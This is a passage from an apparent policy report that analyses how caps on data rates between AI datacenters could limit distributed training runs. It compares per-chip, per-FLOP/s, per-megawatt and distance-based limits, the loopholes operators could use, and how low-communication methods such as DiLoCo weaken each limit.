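Accelerators are the easiest to count, since inspectors can compare purchase records with what they find in the racks. But "GPU" is ambiguous, because each of Nvidia's recent GPUs is a package that contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) reports that the four largest cloud providers had bought 1.8 million Blackwell packages, containing 3.6 million dies. Nvidia originally named its Rubin rack NVL144 after the number of dies,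 then switched to NVL72, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). At 10 Mbps per GPU, that rack would get 720 Mbps if each package counts as a GPU, or 1,440 Mbps if each die does.

Counting accelerators also ignores differences between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer ones were faster. A limit per accelerator would have reflected only part of that increase in computing power.

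As chips get faster, a fixed limit per accelerator allows fewer bytes per operation. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. Part of that growth comes from storing numbers with fewer bits, which lets a chip process more of them at once. For 16-bit numbers alone, performance has grown 36% a year, according to Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. After five years at these rates, a limit per accelerator would allow only a tenth to a fifth as many bytes per operation as at the start.

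FLOP/s comes closer to what determines the bandwidth training needs. An inspector can calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by the speed on the data sheet, but that speed depends on the number format. A Rubin GPU reaches 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers and 35 × 10¹⁵ in 4-bit training. According to Epoch AI, halving the number of bits usually about doubles a chip's speed, but going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers more than quadruples Rubin's.

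MIRI gives its threshold of 16 H100s as both 15,840 trillion FLOP/s and 253,440 trillion "FLOP-bits" per second, which is the speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. The two are equivalent for an H100 at 16 bits. But about four Rubin GPUs reach the threshold in 16-bit FLOP/s, while fewer than two reach it in FLOP-bits at their 8-bit or 4-bit speed. If a link cap didn't specify the unit, operators could pick whichever gave them more bandwidth.

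The right format is the one developers train in. A limit based on 16-bit speed becomes stricter as they move to 4-bit training, because the chips perform more operations for the same bandwidth. A limit based on 4-bit speed is too loose if large models still need 16-bit training, since a Rubin GPU would get almost nine times the intended bandwidth for each operation it performed. This problem may become less serious, since formats have little or no room to shrink below 4 bits, according to Epoch AI.

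Even a well-chosen format only approximates useful speed. Nvidia projects that training a large sparse model takes a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as GB200 GPUs, although a Rubin GPU is only 1.6 times as fast at 16-bit. The volume of text doesn't follow FLOP/s closely either. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. If traffic between sites outgrows computing capacity by that much, a limit per FLOP/s that just fits ordinary use would be too tight within a year or two.

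### Counting megawatts or memory

Power is the hardest of the three quantities to hide, and inspectors can read it from a meter without entering the computer halls. Under a limit proportional to power, chips that a site doesn't have the electricity to run don't increase its allowance.

The disadvantage of a limit per megawatt is that it allows fewer bytes per operation as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI finds that computation per watt improves by 40% a year for leading AI GPUs and 26% for a broader set. As a rough check, the B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, or about 32% more each year. At 40% a year, the limit would allow less than a fifth as many bytes per operation after five years.

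Sites also keep drawing more power, so the allowance would still grow. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the largest datacenter's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, the largest allowance under a limit per megawatt would grow by a factor of 2.3 each year. Computing capacity at the largest site has doubled every seven months, so the largest allowance under a limit per FLOP/s would grow by a factor of 3.3 each year.

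A rule based on power needs a definition of which power counts. A typical AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI, but Nvidia's figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt facility works out to 2,500 watts per GPU. Part of the difference is that Rubin is a bigger chip, and the rest is power for processors, networking, cooling and other equipment. If the rule counted the whole facility's power, a site with inefficient cooling would get more bandwidth than an efficient one with the same chips. If it counted actual consumption, an operator could raise its allowance by running chips on pointless work. The rated power of the computing equipment is probably the best basis, although inspectors would have to look inside the building to check it.

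A limit proportional to memory doesn't require choosing a number format, because a chip's memory capacity is the same whatever format the data is in. Memory has also grown at about the same rate as 16-bit speed. A Rubin GPU has 3.6 times the memory of an H100 and four times the 16-bit speed. However, this compares only two chips from one company, and the pattern may not continue.

A limit based on memory would have to specify high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits next to the processor. A Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of it and up to 54 TB of slower memory attached to its CPUs, so counting both would multiply the allowance by up to 3.6. Excluding the slower memory carries some risk, because Lucid Computing's analysis assumes that a developer could use it to hold part of the data structures used to train a model. The limit would also reward operators for buying chips with more high-bandwidth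 memory, and those chips can hold larger models.

Of the four measures, FLOP/s in a named format suits training best. Inspectors could still do most of their work by counting chips if the regulator published a rating for each chip model, such as four H100-equivalents for a Rubin GPU. Electricity use would then be a useful check on the total.

### When a site doubles its speed

Suppose a site with 100,000 accelerators and an allowance of 1 Tbps doubles its computing speed. It might install the same number of chips, each twice as fast and using twice the power. Or it might install twice as many chips at the old speed, each using half the power.

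| Site | Limit per accelerator | Limit per FLOP/s | Limit per megawatt | Break-even rate for two such sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 Tbps | 1 Tbps | 1 Tbps | 4.4 Tbps |
| Twice the speed, same number of chips | 1 Tbps | 2 Tbps | 2 Tbps | 8.9 Tbps |
| Twice the speed, same power | 2 Tbps | 2 Tbps | 1 Tbps | 8.9 Tbps |

Only the limit per FLOP/s doubles in both cases. Two linked sites then still train at 22.5% of the speed of one, but their joint run is twice as fast as before, equivalent to 45,000 old accelerators instead of 22,500.

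If the allowance stays at 1 Tbps, the joint run remains at 22,500 and falls to about 11% of what one site can do alone. The single site has still doubled its speed, even though the lower percentage makes the limit look stricter. If the law caps each site in FLOP/s, a site already at the cap cannot legally make either upgrade. If it caps each site in megawatts, a site at the cap can make the same-power upgrade and, at current rates, could repeat it about every two years.

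The ceiling and the link cap should therefore be based on the same unit. Suppose a ceiling in FLOP/s allows either 100,000 Rubin GPUs or about 400,000 H100s. A link cap of 10 Mbps per accelerator would give the site with Rubin GPUs 1 Tbps and the site with H100s 4 Tbps, though both compute at the same speed.

### Links between unequal sites

A rule that limits each link must specify which end determines the limit. The example in the table is a site with 100,000 accelerators linked to one with 1,000, again at 10 Mbps per accelerator. The last column shows how many of these small sites two large ones would need as relays, in addition to their direct link, to reach their break-even rate of 4.4 Tbps.

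| Basis | Allowed rate | Time to copy a 6 TB model | Relay sites needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller end | 10 Gbps | 80 minutes | 344 |
| Average of the two | 505 Gbps | 95 seconds | 7 |
| Sum of the two | 1,010 Gbps | 48 seconds | 3 |

The unequal pair has little reason to train together, because the small site would increase training speed by only 1% and the link would need about 4.5 Tbps in each direction. As Epoch AI explains in its ten-gigawatt plan, sites can divide each batch in proportion to their compute, but each link must still carry updates for the whole model.

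That requirement depends on the combined compute of the two sites, which is an argument for basing the limit on their average, because every pair would then get the same share of what it needs. (Using the sum would double every limit, so a regulator would have to halve k.) Relays are a stronger argument against the average, because seven small sites acting as relays would be enough to defeat the limit between two large ones, while a limit based on the smaller site in each pair would take hundreds to defeat.

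Limiting each site's total outgoing traffic avoids the question. The large site could send 1 Tbps to the small one, enough to copy the model in 48 seconds, but the small site could send or forward only 10 Gbps. Relays wouldn't help the large sites, because everything they sent would count against their own totals. Like any fast one-way connection, the one from the large site to the small one would still permit reinforcement learning across the two sites.

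Limits based on totals also put groups of unequal sites at a disadvantage. The sites in Epoch AI's plan range from 300 to 800 megawatts and average about 435. Each has to pass the same amount of data around the ring, so under a strict limit per megawatt, the smallest site would slow down the rest. The group would train about 31% slower than 23 equal sites with the same total power. A developer planning around the limit would build sites of equal size.

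### Idle chips and inflated declarations

Unlike a fixed limit, a proportional one gives operators a reason to exaggerate the size of their sites. Suppose two sites each have 20,000 accelerators but declare 100,000. Their allowances rise from 200 Gbps to 1 Tbps, and their joint run speeds up from the equivalent of 4,500 accelerators to 22,500, slightly faster than either site alone.

At a limit of 10 Mbps per accelerator, an operator would have to overstate a site's compute about 4.4 times to reach break-even, so counting errors of 10% or 20% do little harm. A site with 20,000 GB200 GPUs would use about 54 megawatts and one with 100,000 about 270, a difference that should be obvious from the electricity supply. At 30 Mbps, overstating compute by 50% would be enough to reach break-even.

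If both rules rely on the same declaration, the ceiling on site size also limits exaggeration, because no operator can declare more compute than the ceiling allows. Operators far below the ceiling would like to report more compute than they have, while those close to it would like to report less. In the worst case, every site claims to be exactly at the ceiling, and the proportional limit becomes a fixed limit of k × C. Inflated declarations can therefore remove the extra strictness toward small sites, but they don't let a joint run exceed the bound that this fixed limit would have set.

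Operators could also raise their allowance without cheating by keeping old chips, but they would give up the money an idle H100 could be earning. Epoch AI reports that older chips stay in wide use after developers stop training frontier models on them, and that AI companies want more chips than they can buy. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "You can't give Hopper away", referring to the generation that includes the H100. Padding a site would be cheap if that were literally true, but Huang was promoting the next generation at the time. An H100 would add as much to the allowance as a Rubin GPU under a limit per accelerator, but only a quarter as much under a limit per FLOP/s.

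However, the old chips don't have to sit idle. If 80,000 of a site's 100,000 accelerators answer users at 3 Mbps each, they use 240 Gbps of its 1 Tbps. The other 20,000 could use the remaining 760 Gbps for joint training, or 38 Mbps each, which is close to break-even. The operator could get past break-even by compressing the answers. The site could still train faster alone with all its chips, so this doesn't get around the ceiling. But "10 Mbps per accelerator" is the site's average, and its training chips can get more than that.

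Inspectors need a reliable inventory of hardware to check what operators declare. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses ways to show auditors which devices belong to a training cluster. It also describes an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or the total bandwidth between them, set according to what the operator has permission to do. A proportional limit could use similar equipment, with the allowance tied to verified compute.

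A proportional limit creates less extra work if the law also caps compute per site, because inspectors must then count compute anyway. The main addition is keeping the count current. Each time an operator added chips, the regulator would have to confirm the new total before raising the bandwidth allowance. Updating the allowance once a year would be simpler, but a fast-growing site might have to wait months for bandwidth its users needed.

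Enforcement through installed equipment would also be less precise. Each optical channel in Epoch AI's network design carries 800 Gbps, enough for 80,000 accelerators at 10 Mbps each. A site with 100,000 accelerators would have to use only one channel, or install two and rely on a limiter that inspectors trust. Smaller sites would need slower equipment, and the regulator would have to approve a different configuration for almost every size of site.

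## Limits that vary with distance or latency

Fixed and proportional limits treat a 10-kilometer link and a 5,000-kilometer link alike. A regulator might want to treat them differently if distance made joint training harder, or if ordinary traffic needed more bandwidth on short routes than on long ones. The evidence is weak for the first and somewhat better for the second.

No published proposal appears to set a data-rate limit that varies with distance or latency. Sarbakysh and Moskvin apply one threshold to every pair of machines. But Article II of MIRI's draft treaty, from *If Anyone Builds It*, counts chips as one cluster if they are "physically co-located", no matter how slow the connection between them. It doesn't define how close the chips must be, but one of its examples is three servers in the same building.

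### How delay affects training

Each kilometer of fiber delays a signal by about 5 microseconds. To synchronize, two sites first combine their gradients and then share the results, so every exchange includes one round trip:

exchange time = round-trip delay + data / data rate.

In the two-site example, each update of a trillion-parameter model takes 1.8 seconds of computing and requires sending 16 terabits. Sending the data at 8.9 Tbps also takes 1.8 seconds, regardless of distance. The table compares the round-trip time with the computing time. The last column covers a different method, in which the sites split each layer's arithmetic between them.

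| Fiber length | Round trip | Share of computing time | Total delay per update if sites split every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.1 ms | 0.006% | 0.024 seconds |
| 100 km | 1 ms | 0.06% | 0.24 seconds |
| 1,000 km | 10 ms | 0.6% | 2.4 seconds |
| 5,000 km | 50 ms | 2.8% | 12 seconds |

The delay has little effect on data-parallel training, which needs only one exchange per update. The effect is larger for smaller models because their updates take less time to compute. With 100 billion parameters, 50 milliseconds would be 28% of the computing time. A strict cap makes distance matter less. At 100 Gbps, sending the 16 terabits takes 160 seconds, and 5,000 kilometers of fiber adds only 0.03% to that.

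Delay alone would make the second site worthless only if the round trip reached 1.8 seconds. That would take 180,000 kilometers of fiber in each direction, enough to circle the Earth more than four times.

Splitting each layer across sites, known as tensor parallelism, is much more sensitive to latency. The sites have to combine their results after almost every step, and Epoch AI counts four exchanges per layer for each update. A model with 120 layers would need 480 exchanges, each taking at least the one-way delay between sites. At 1,000 kilometers, the sites would spend more time waiting than computing.

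The amount of data is an even bigger obstacle to tensor parallelism. If the layers were as wide as those of Llama 3.1 405B, each of the 480 exchanges would carry about 16 terabits, as much as a full set of gradients. Any cap that restricts data parallelism therefore rules out tensor parallelism at every distance, without a separate rule for long links.

Delay is small even in Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design. Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometers of fiber, and switches at the 23 sites add less than a millisecond. Together, these delays are about 0.5% of the time one update takes.

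### Tests over long distances

Nvidia tested data-parallel training between cities with Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters. It trained the model on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. The split run kept over 96% of the speed of the Chicago-only run, and useful computation fell from 51% to 49% of the GPUs' peak.

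The round trip took 21 milliseconds, about twice as long as it would over 1,000 kilometers of fiber, so the route was probably much longer than the straight-line distance. Nvidia, which sells equipment for such networks, doesn't give the link's data rate. The test is good evidence that delay is manageable, but it doesn't show how much bandwidth the sites needed.

Li and colleagues found larger effects in simulations of 100,000 GPUs at Meta. They raised the delay between buildings from 50 to 1,000 microseconds, the equivalent of about 200 kilometers of fiber. Each update took 7% longer with data parallelism between the buildings and 10% longer with pipeline parallelism. The simple formula gives a much smaller slowdown because it assumes one efficient exchange per update, while the simulated software exchanges gradients and parameters separately for each group of layers.

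Distance slows training more when the network loses packets. With one packet in 5,000 lost, the same increase in delay made updates take 30% longer with data parallelism and 93% longer with pipeline parallelism. After a loss, the simulated network resends everything that followed the missing packet, which is more data on a longer link. For a 400 Gbps link with a 56-millisecond round trip, Prasanna estimates that losing one packet in 100,000 would cut useful throughput to 24% of capacity, and losing one in a million would cut it to 76%.

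Developers can reduce these losses. Some network cards resend only the missing packets, and dedicated fiber tends to lose fewer packets than a shared network. Developers can also change how GPUs exchange gradients. One of Li and colleagues' simulations slowed down sharply at 1,000 microseconds because it passed small pieces of data around rings of 1,024 GPUs. Nvidia's software avoids this by adding up the gradients within each datacenter first, so that only the totals cross the long link.

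Keeping the most frequent exchanges close together also reduces the effect of distance. In Meta's training runs, these exchanges, including those for tensor parallelism, stay within one zone of a building. Pipeline parallelism connects zones, and only data parallelism, which accounts for 11.3% of the traffic, connects buildings.

Companies still prefer to build close together. According to Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025), latency affects the performance of Meta's current clusters, so the company looks for new sites near existing ones and expands outward. Short links also need simpler equipment. Meta uses different optics for distances up to about 3 kilometers, from there to 10 kilometers, and over 10 kilometers, and links longer than 150 kilometers need large amplifier sites along the route. These are reasons to expect joint training between nearby sites first, but a government or company that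 could not build its sites close together could use longer links.

### Traffic within a cloud region and between regions

Cloud companies group their datacenters into regions. *Beyond the mega-data center* (Dukic, Khanna et al., 2020) describes regions of 5 to 20 datacenters within tens of kilometers of each other. Microsoft Azure limits the fiber between any two datacenters in a region to 120 kilometers.

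Operators keep these distances short partly to store the same data in several places at once. Under synchronous replication, a program must wait for a second datacenter to confirm each change. A thousand changes made one after another would add a second of waiting over 100 kilometers of fiber and ten seconds over 1,000 kilometers. Microsoft's *What are availability zones?* gives a target round-trip time of less than about 2 milliseconds between groups of datacenters in one region. The groups are usually within 100 kilometers of each other. AWS's *Availability Zones* gives a similar limit of about 60 miles for Amazon's cloud, where dedicated fiber connects the sites.

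Over longer distances, companies copy data without making programs wait for the copy to finish. According to AWS's *Regional services*, Amazon doesn't offer synchronous replication between regions. AWS's *REL10-BP01 Deploy the workload to multiple locations* describes continuous copying that may lag behind the original. Copying this way changes the timing of the traffic more than its volume, since a company that copies all its data sends the same number of bytes at any distance.

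In practice, companies build far more capacity for short links than for long ones. Dukic and colleagues report about a hundred times as many network ports for traffic between datacenters in a region as for traffic that leaves it. Port counts measure capacity rather than use, and the figure predates the current wave of AI datacenters. Mauldin (2026), in *Connecting the AI Revolution*, finds no simple, uniform answer to how AI will affect demand on long routes.

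There is a reasonable case for higher limits on short links, at least for ordinary cloud storage. But training traffic is also growing fastest on these links. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) reports that the connections joining datacenter regions into large AI clusters carry 16 to 48 petabits per second per pair of regions. According to an earlier Meta account, the capacity between one pair of AI sites is twice that of the company's entire global backbone, which it had built over ten years. A regulator who based the limit on existing short-link traffic would therefore set it high enough to allow the training traffic it was meant to restrict.

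Much of the older regional traffic also runs between general-purpose datacenters, so a cap on links between AI sites would not affect it.

### Distance bands

The simplest distance-dependent limit has two or more distance bands, each with its own bandwidth cap. For example, a pair of AI sites might get 10 Tbps if they are within 100 kilometers of each other and 100 Gbps if they are further apart. That would leave plenty of bandwidth for copying data within a region.

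It would also let two nearby sites with 100,000 accelerators each train together at full speed, since they need only 8.9 Tbps. If the same sites were slightly more than 100 kilometers apart, they would train only as fast as 2,250 accelerators, so developers would build just inside the boundary. The extra kilometer would add 10 microseconds to the round trip and would not otherwise affect what the sites could do together.

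A boundary between distance bands would probably cause the least disruption where few existing links are close to it in length. Slides by Filer and Baca (2019) show Azure using one kind of optical equipment for links under 100 kilometers and another for longer ones. An answer on Microsoft Q&A's *Distance between Azure Zones* gives a target of at least 300 miles (483 kilometers) between regions, although Azure can't meet it everywhere. Few of Azure's existing links would therefore be close to a boundary at 200 or 300 kilometers. But a wider first band would let a developer fit more sites into it.

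Relays are another weakness, because nine small datacenters spaced evenly along a 1,000-kilometer route would divide it into ten links that each qualify for 10 Tbps. To prevent this, inspectors would have to measure the distance from the original sender to the final recipient, which can't be determined from link lengths. Singh, Bjørner and Shoham (2021) found that in 30% of the regions on a large cloud company's backbone, 60% of the traffic was only passing through.

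The law would also have to specify how to measure distance. Fiber rarely follows a straight line, and Dukic and colleagues cite an industry rule of thumb that routes are about twice as long as the straight-line distance. A 100-kilometer band based on straight lines would then include links with around 200 kilometers of fiber. Straight-line distance is easy to check on a map, while checking route length requires the operator's network plans or a survey of the cable.

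Round-trip time is a good alternative when short links get the higher limit, because an operator can slow a signal down but can't make it travel faster than light does in fiber. A reply within one millisecond proves that the route is no longer than about 100 kilometers, if the reply comes from the other site. Microsoft's *Azure network latency* shows that frequent measurement is practical, since Azure measures round-trip times between its regions every minute and publishes monthly medians.

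A limit based on round-trip time can also penalize nearby datacenters for the layout of their network. In an example based on the Tokyo area, Dukic and colleagues compare a direct 19-kilometer connection, with a round trip of 0.2 milliseconds, to a route through a central hub, with a round trip of up to 1.2 milliseconds. An operator that uses the hub would have to install a direct connection to prove how close its sites are.

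A regulator could instead set stricter limits on short links, where developers find joint training most convenient. The case for this is weaker, because training needs the same data rate on a long link as on a short one, and ordinary traffic needs less. Operators could also fake a longer distance to qualify for a higher limit by sending signals through spools of fiber, as Li and colleagues did to imitate separations of up to 500 kilometers.

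### A limit on rate multiplied by distance

A smoother rule would limit the data rate multiplied by the length of the link, so that doubling the distance halves the allowed rate. The table compares a limit of 100 Tbps-kilometers with the two bands above. Speeds are for the two sites in the example, with one fully busy site equal to 1.

| Fiber length | Rate under the bands | Speed | Rate under the product limit | Speed |
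|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 10 Tbps | 2 | 10 Tbps | 2 |
| 100 km | 10 Tbps | 2 | 1 Tbps | 0.23 |
| 1,000 km | 0.1 Tbps | 0.02 | 0.1 Tbps | 0.02 |
| 5,000 km | 0.1 Tbps | 0.02 | 0.02 Tbps | 0.005 |

Under the product limit, the allowance falls smoothly with distance, but two sites within the break-even distance of about 23 kilometers would still get at least 4.4 Tbps and could gain from training together. The allowance also grows without bound as the distance shrinks, so the rule would need a maximum rate for very short links.

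A link's data rate multiplied by its length determines how much data is in the fiber at any moment. At 100 Tbps-kilometers, that is about 62 megabytes. This amount matters to network engineers because switches need enough memory to handle data still in transit, and Meta uses switches with large buffers for its long links. The product of rate and length also roughly tracks the cost of a network, which rises with both. But synchronization depends on how much data arrives per second, so the product is a poor measure of what a link contributes to training.

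Relays are even more useful under this rule than under bands. Dividing a link into ten equal parts allows each part to run ten times as fast. With 44 relays, two sites 1,000 kilometers apart could exchange 4.5 Tbps, just above break-even. Capping the sum of rate times length across an operator's network would remove this advantage, since ten links of 100 kilometers would count the same as one of 1,000 kilometers at the same rate. But such a cap would penalize companies with many small sites, and the law would need a way to divide shared cables among their users.

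Measurement errors also matter more under a product limit than under bands, where they affect only links close to a boundary. If a route is twice as long as the straight line between its endpoints, a product limit based on route length allows half the bandwidth of one based on straight-line distance. A limit based on round-trip time would give the direct connection in the Tokyo example six times the bandwidth of the connection through the hub.

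### Counting nearby buildings as one site

Distance could also determine which buildings count as one site under the ceiling on compute. All of a company's AI buildings within a certain radius would share one compute allowance, and the link cap would apply only to links that extend beyond that radius. The company could then use fast connections within the site for training, backups or anything else, because the ceiling would already limit the largest training run.

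Limiting the links between sites makes it much less valuable for a developer to build just outside the radius. Suppose the ceiling is 100,000 accelerators within a radius of 100 kilometers. Two buildings with 60,000 accelerators each would be illegal if they were 99 kilometers apart, because together they exceed the ceiling. At 101 kilometers they would be two legal sites, but with a slow link between them. The developer could not use all 120,000 accelerators for one efficient training run in either case.

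A radius of 1 or 2 kilometers would be too small to keep some campuses together. According to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*, Meta's planned Hyperion campus in Louisiana will stretch about as far as from lower Manhattan to Central Park. A radius of around 10 kilometers would keep most campuses together. A 100-kilometer radius would also combine the two WhiteFibre datacenters, which are 83 kilometers apart. But it would make a cloud company's whole region share one allowance, even where the company had spread out its buildings to protect customers from floods and power cuts.

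Sites in a long row create a harder problem. Suppose 30 sites are spaced 80 kilometers apart, so that each is within 100 kilometers of only its immediate neighbors. If the law adds up the compute within 100 kilometers of each site, every total includes at most three sites, so each site could hold a third of the ceiling. But the links between neighbors would all be exempt from the cap, so the sites could pass gradients along the row and back, and train together with ten times the permitted compute.

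The law could prevent this by treating the whole row as one site, but a single site might then stretch across a country. Alternatively, the law could require each building to belong to exactly one declared site, with all buildings in a site within 100 kilometers of each other. The link cap would apply between declared sites even if they were close together. This would close the loophole without merging distant buildings into one site, but inspectors would have to watch for unreported cables between neighboring sites.

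Straight-line distance would be the best measure for these limits. Operators would want their buildings to seem far apart so that each got its own allowance. They could add fiber to increase the route length or the round-trip time, but they couldn't change where the buildings appear on a satellite image.

Deciding whose buildings count toward the ceiling is also difficult. If the law counted each company's buildings separately, two companies could avoid the ceiling by each building half of a cluster on opposite sides of a road. If it counted all companies' buildings together, areas with many datacenters might exceed the ceiling even if their owners were unrelated.

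The draft treaty's definition of a cluster suggests a way around both this and the problem of long rows. Under that definition, chips also count together if the links between their servers are fast enough. A law could likewise treat any group of buildings joined by links above the cap as one site, regardless of distance or ownership. Operators could then choose between fast links with one shared compute allowance and slow links with separate allowances. Distance would matter mainly for inspections. Inspectors could presume that buildings within a few kilometers of each other, where hiding a cable is easiest, are connected unless the operators let them check.

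## How new training methods change what each limit allows

The limits in the previous sections assume that sites exchange a full set of uncompressed updates after every batch. Training methods published since 2023 need far less bandwidth because they increase both the number of steps between synchronizations (H in the formula for R) and the compression factor (q). A 2026 training run of a 72-billion-parameter model reduced its traffic by a factor of about 2,200 this way.

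### Fewer exchanges and smaller updates

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023). In each round, all sites start with the same copy of the model, and each trains its copy alone for H steps. Each site then calculates how much its parameters have changed, and the sites average these changes. A second optimizer uses the average to update the shared copy they started the round with, and every site continues from the result.

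Suppose a parameter starts at 1.0, and after 100 steps it has reached 1.2 at one site and 1.4 at the other. The sites average their movements to get 0.3, exchanging data once instead of 100 times. The second optimizer also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so the new shared value may end up a little above or below 1.3.

The result differs from that of ordinary training because each site takes its local steps without the other's updates. The copies of the model drift apart, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that more local steps make the averaged update a less accurate estimate of how the model should change.

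The original DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not peak traffic. When the time for an exchange comes, the sites have to send everything at once and wait for it to arrive. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) made three changes in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*:

- The sites exchange a few layers at a time on a staggered schedule.
- They keep training during the exchange and blend in the result some steps later.
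- They send 4 bits per parameter instead of 32, with no sign of worse results in models of up to billions of parameters.

The first two changes affect how a regulator should define a limit. The original DiLoCo runs faster under an hourly average than under a limit on the peak rate, but Streaming DiLoCo spreads its traffic out, so for it a peak limit is hardly stricter than an average one. Overlap also removes most of the remaining case for distance-dependent limits. In the two-site example, a hundred steps take about three minutes, while a round trip over 5,000 kilometers takes 50 milliseconds.

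Sites can also compress updates by sending only the largest changes. Each site stores the rest and adds it to its next update, so repeated small changes in the same direction add up until they are large enough to send.

Researchers were still refining these ideas in late 2026. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies of the model differ slightly after each round, which reduces waiting time. *LACCO* (November 2026) accumulates updates locally and overlaps communication with computation.

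### Results from 2023 to 2026

In the first DiLoCo experiments, eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training and produced equally good language models. The models were small, and it was not yet known whether the method would work for larger ones.

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 10 billion parameters and simulated the bandwidth that larger ones would need. The table gives some of their results, in Gbps. With two sites, the break-even point is 50% utilization, because two sites that each compute half the time do as much work as one site that computes all the time.

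| Method | Llama 3 405B, busy 50% of the time | Llama 3 405B, busy 95% | DeepSeek-V3, busy 50% | DeepSeek-V3, busy 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 126.5 | 323.8 | 323.8 | 686.6 |
| 10 local steps | 19.3 | 184.2 | 49.4 | 390.7 |
| 100 local steps | 2.0 | 33.9 | 4.3 | 72.0 |
| 300 local steps | 0.7 | 13.3 | 1.7 | 28.1 |

We can check the formula for R against the first number. In the simulation, one training step of Llama 3 405B is assumed to take 26 seconds. Sending 2 bytes per parameter in that time requires 249 Gbps, and half of that is 125 Gbps, almost exactly the simulated figure.

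A hundred local steps cut the break-even rate by a factor of 63 for Llama and 75 for DeepSeek-V3, but cut the rate needed for 95% by a factor of only about ten. The simulated sites use the original DiLoCo, so they must wait for each exchange, and keeping that wait short takes a fast link. Douillard and colleagues found in their own simulations that 1 to 5 Gbps was enough for 95% with streaming and overlap, while ordinary training needed 100 to 300 Gbps.

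These figures are for much smaller sites than those in the two-site example. Two sites of 100,000 accelerators would finish a step of Llama 3 405B in about 0.7 seconds, so they would need roughly 36 times the bandwidth in the table.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) describes a training method that doesn't require sites to keep pace with each other. At each step, a central program collects a small part of the model from whichever sites are ready, merges what it has and sends the result back. Slow or broken sites miss a turn without delaying the others. In one test with two generations of TPU, the slowest group was 18% behind the fastest before Google added artificial delays. The resulting model was about as good as one from a run in which every group waited for the slowest. A developer with sites of different sizes or ages would therefore lose less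 than in a synchronized ring.

Google's main motive was reliability. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for training split into eight decoupled groups. Developers of very large models therefore have a reason to adopt these methods even without a link cap, and the methods will probably keep improving whatever regulators do.

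*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of training over ordinary internet connections. Volunteers trained a dense model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, most with eight B200 GPUs each, and they exchanged updates every 30 steps.

Each update contains one in 64 of the parameter changes, and each of those takes 2 bits for its size and 12 bits for its position. That averages 0.22 bits per parameter, or 1/146 of the 32 bits in an uncompressed change. The two-site example uses 16 bits instead of 32, so q would be 73 there. Multiplying 73 by the 30 local steps gives the factor of about 2,200.

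The reported speeds are hard to reconcile. Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds on average, after 20 minutes of computing, with each participant limited to 110 Mbps of upload and 500 Mbps of download. But one compressed update is about 2 GB, and downloading 19 of them at 500 Mbps takes about ten minutes. The limits may have applied to each GPU instead. If they applied to each participant, the GPUs would have been busy about two-thirds of the time instead of the reported 94.5%, which would still be enough to train the model.

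This kind of compression also becomes less effective as sites are added. Each site picks different changes to send, so the sum of many updates contains much more data than any one of them, and the participants download every update separately. If ten sites sent their updates directly to each other, each would send nine copies of its update, five times as much data as in a ring that adds the updates up along the way.

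### What happens to fixed and proportional limits

In the two-site example, 100 local steps cut the required bandwidth from 8.9 Tbps to 89 Gbps, and adding fourfold compression lowers it to about 22 Gbps. With Covenant-72B's settings, the sites would need 4 Gbps.

H and q appear in the same place in the bounds for fixed and proportional limits, so both limits become looser by the same factor:

| Limit | Ordinary training | 100 local steps | With fourfold compression |
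|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 100 Gbps per site | 2,250 accelerators at two sites | 225,000 | 900,000 |
| Proportional, 10 Mbps per accelerator | Two sites are slower than one | 12 sites at full speed | 46 sites at full speed |

A limit that combines a fixed part with a compute-proportional part doesn't help, because neither part protects against better training methods. Tying a limit to compute keeps it equally strict for small and large sites and, to some extent, for old and new chips.

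A fixed limit regains some of its strictness as sites grow. The largest site's computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that pace, growth would make up for a factor of 400 in about five years, or in nearly seven if batches grow with the square root of the training data. With chips becoming 1.6 times faster each year, a limit per accelerator would take about 13 years to make up for the same factor, even if batches didn't grow. A limit per FLOP/s would never recover, because faster hardware raises the allowance by as much as the requirement.

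A regulator could instead divide the limit by 400, but training would then need less bandwidth than ordinary use. After a 400-fold reduction, the two sites break even at 0.11 Mbps per accelerator, while Cankaya's estimate for sending answers to users is 3 Mbps. No limit on everything a site sends could prevent the training and still allow answers to users. The limit would have to apply only to links between AI sites, which don't need to carry those answers.

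DiLoCo also allows larger batches. Charles and colleagues found that the best batch size grows by about 27% each time the number of sites doubles. This reduces the required bandwidth by a fifth, on top of the savings from H and q.

### What developers lose, and what nobody has tested

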